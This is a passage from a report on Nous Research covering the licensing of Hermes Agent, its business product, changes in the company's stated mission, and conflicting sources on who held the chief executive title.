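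The license covers Hermes Agent but not the model it runs on, which can be open or closed. Someone who uses a closed model still depends on the company that owns it, so the "run the model yourself" ideal that Malhotra described to Practical AI holds only for users who choose an open one.

Hermes for Businesses, the product that the $90 million is meant to build, is a harder case. Nous says it will let companies choose models by price and purpose, keep their use of AI private and own the knowledge they put into it. Dina does not report the license or the price. If Nous sells hosting, support and administrative controls around an agent that stays free, the product is almost exactly what Malhotra had in mind. But people who remember the podcast might reasonably feel let down if the best features appear only in the business version, even though Nous could still say it had never closed a Hermes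 model.

The company's description of its purpose has also loosened. An earlier version of its website gave the mission as creating open-source language models and supporting their "unrestricted availability and use". In the more recent job advertisement *Machine Learning Engineer, Evals*, Nous speaks of democratizing access to the world's best intelligence and says it has "doubled down" on open source. The newer wording doesn't commit Nous to releasing models of its own. The difference may only reflect a change of copywriter, and Rolnick's October note on the funding explained why Nous's work stays open.

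### Malhotra's title

Three people appear in different sources as chief executive of Nous. Malhotra is the earliest, in the introduction to the April 2024 episode about WorldSim. In Moon.fm's transcript, the podcast's AI co-host, Charlie, introduces "Noose Research CEO Karen Malhotra". The transcription software probably caused the misspellings, but "CEO" is not an obvious mishearing of another title. Two months earlier, the host of Practical AI had introduced Malhotra as a "co-founder and researcher" when Malhotra was there and could have corrected him. Malhotra may have been chief executive briefly while the company was taking shape, but more likely, whoever wrote Charlie's introduction assumed that the founder giving the demonstration held that post.

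An undated copy of Wikipedia's *Nous Research* on another site lists Quesnelle as chief executive and Malhotra as "Head of Behavior". This is the clearest statement that Malhotra had a formal job in model behavior, and it fits their work on WorldSim and their conversation with Yang about the personalities of models. The copy lists Hermes and DisTrO as Nous's products but doesn't mention Hermes Agent, so it probably describes the company before 2026. Rolnick was chief executive by October 2026, but it is unclear when Rolnick took over or whether Malhotra kept the behavior title when the leadership changed. Nous Research's index of its own website lists pages on its principles, research direction and jobs, but none on its staff.

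Malhotra spoke publicly for the company on money and strategy in 2024 and 2025, and Rolnick had taken over that role by 2026. But who gives interviews is weak evidence of who makes decisions inside a company, and a new chief executive would normally be the one to discuss a funding round. The safest description of Malhotra's present position is co-founder, the title Yang used in an August 2026 conversation, which is also the latest dated evidence that Malhotra was still speaking about Nous's work.
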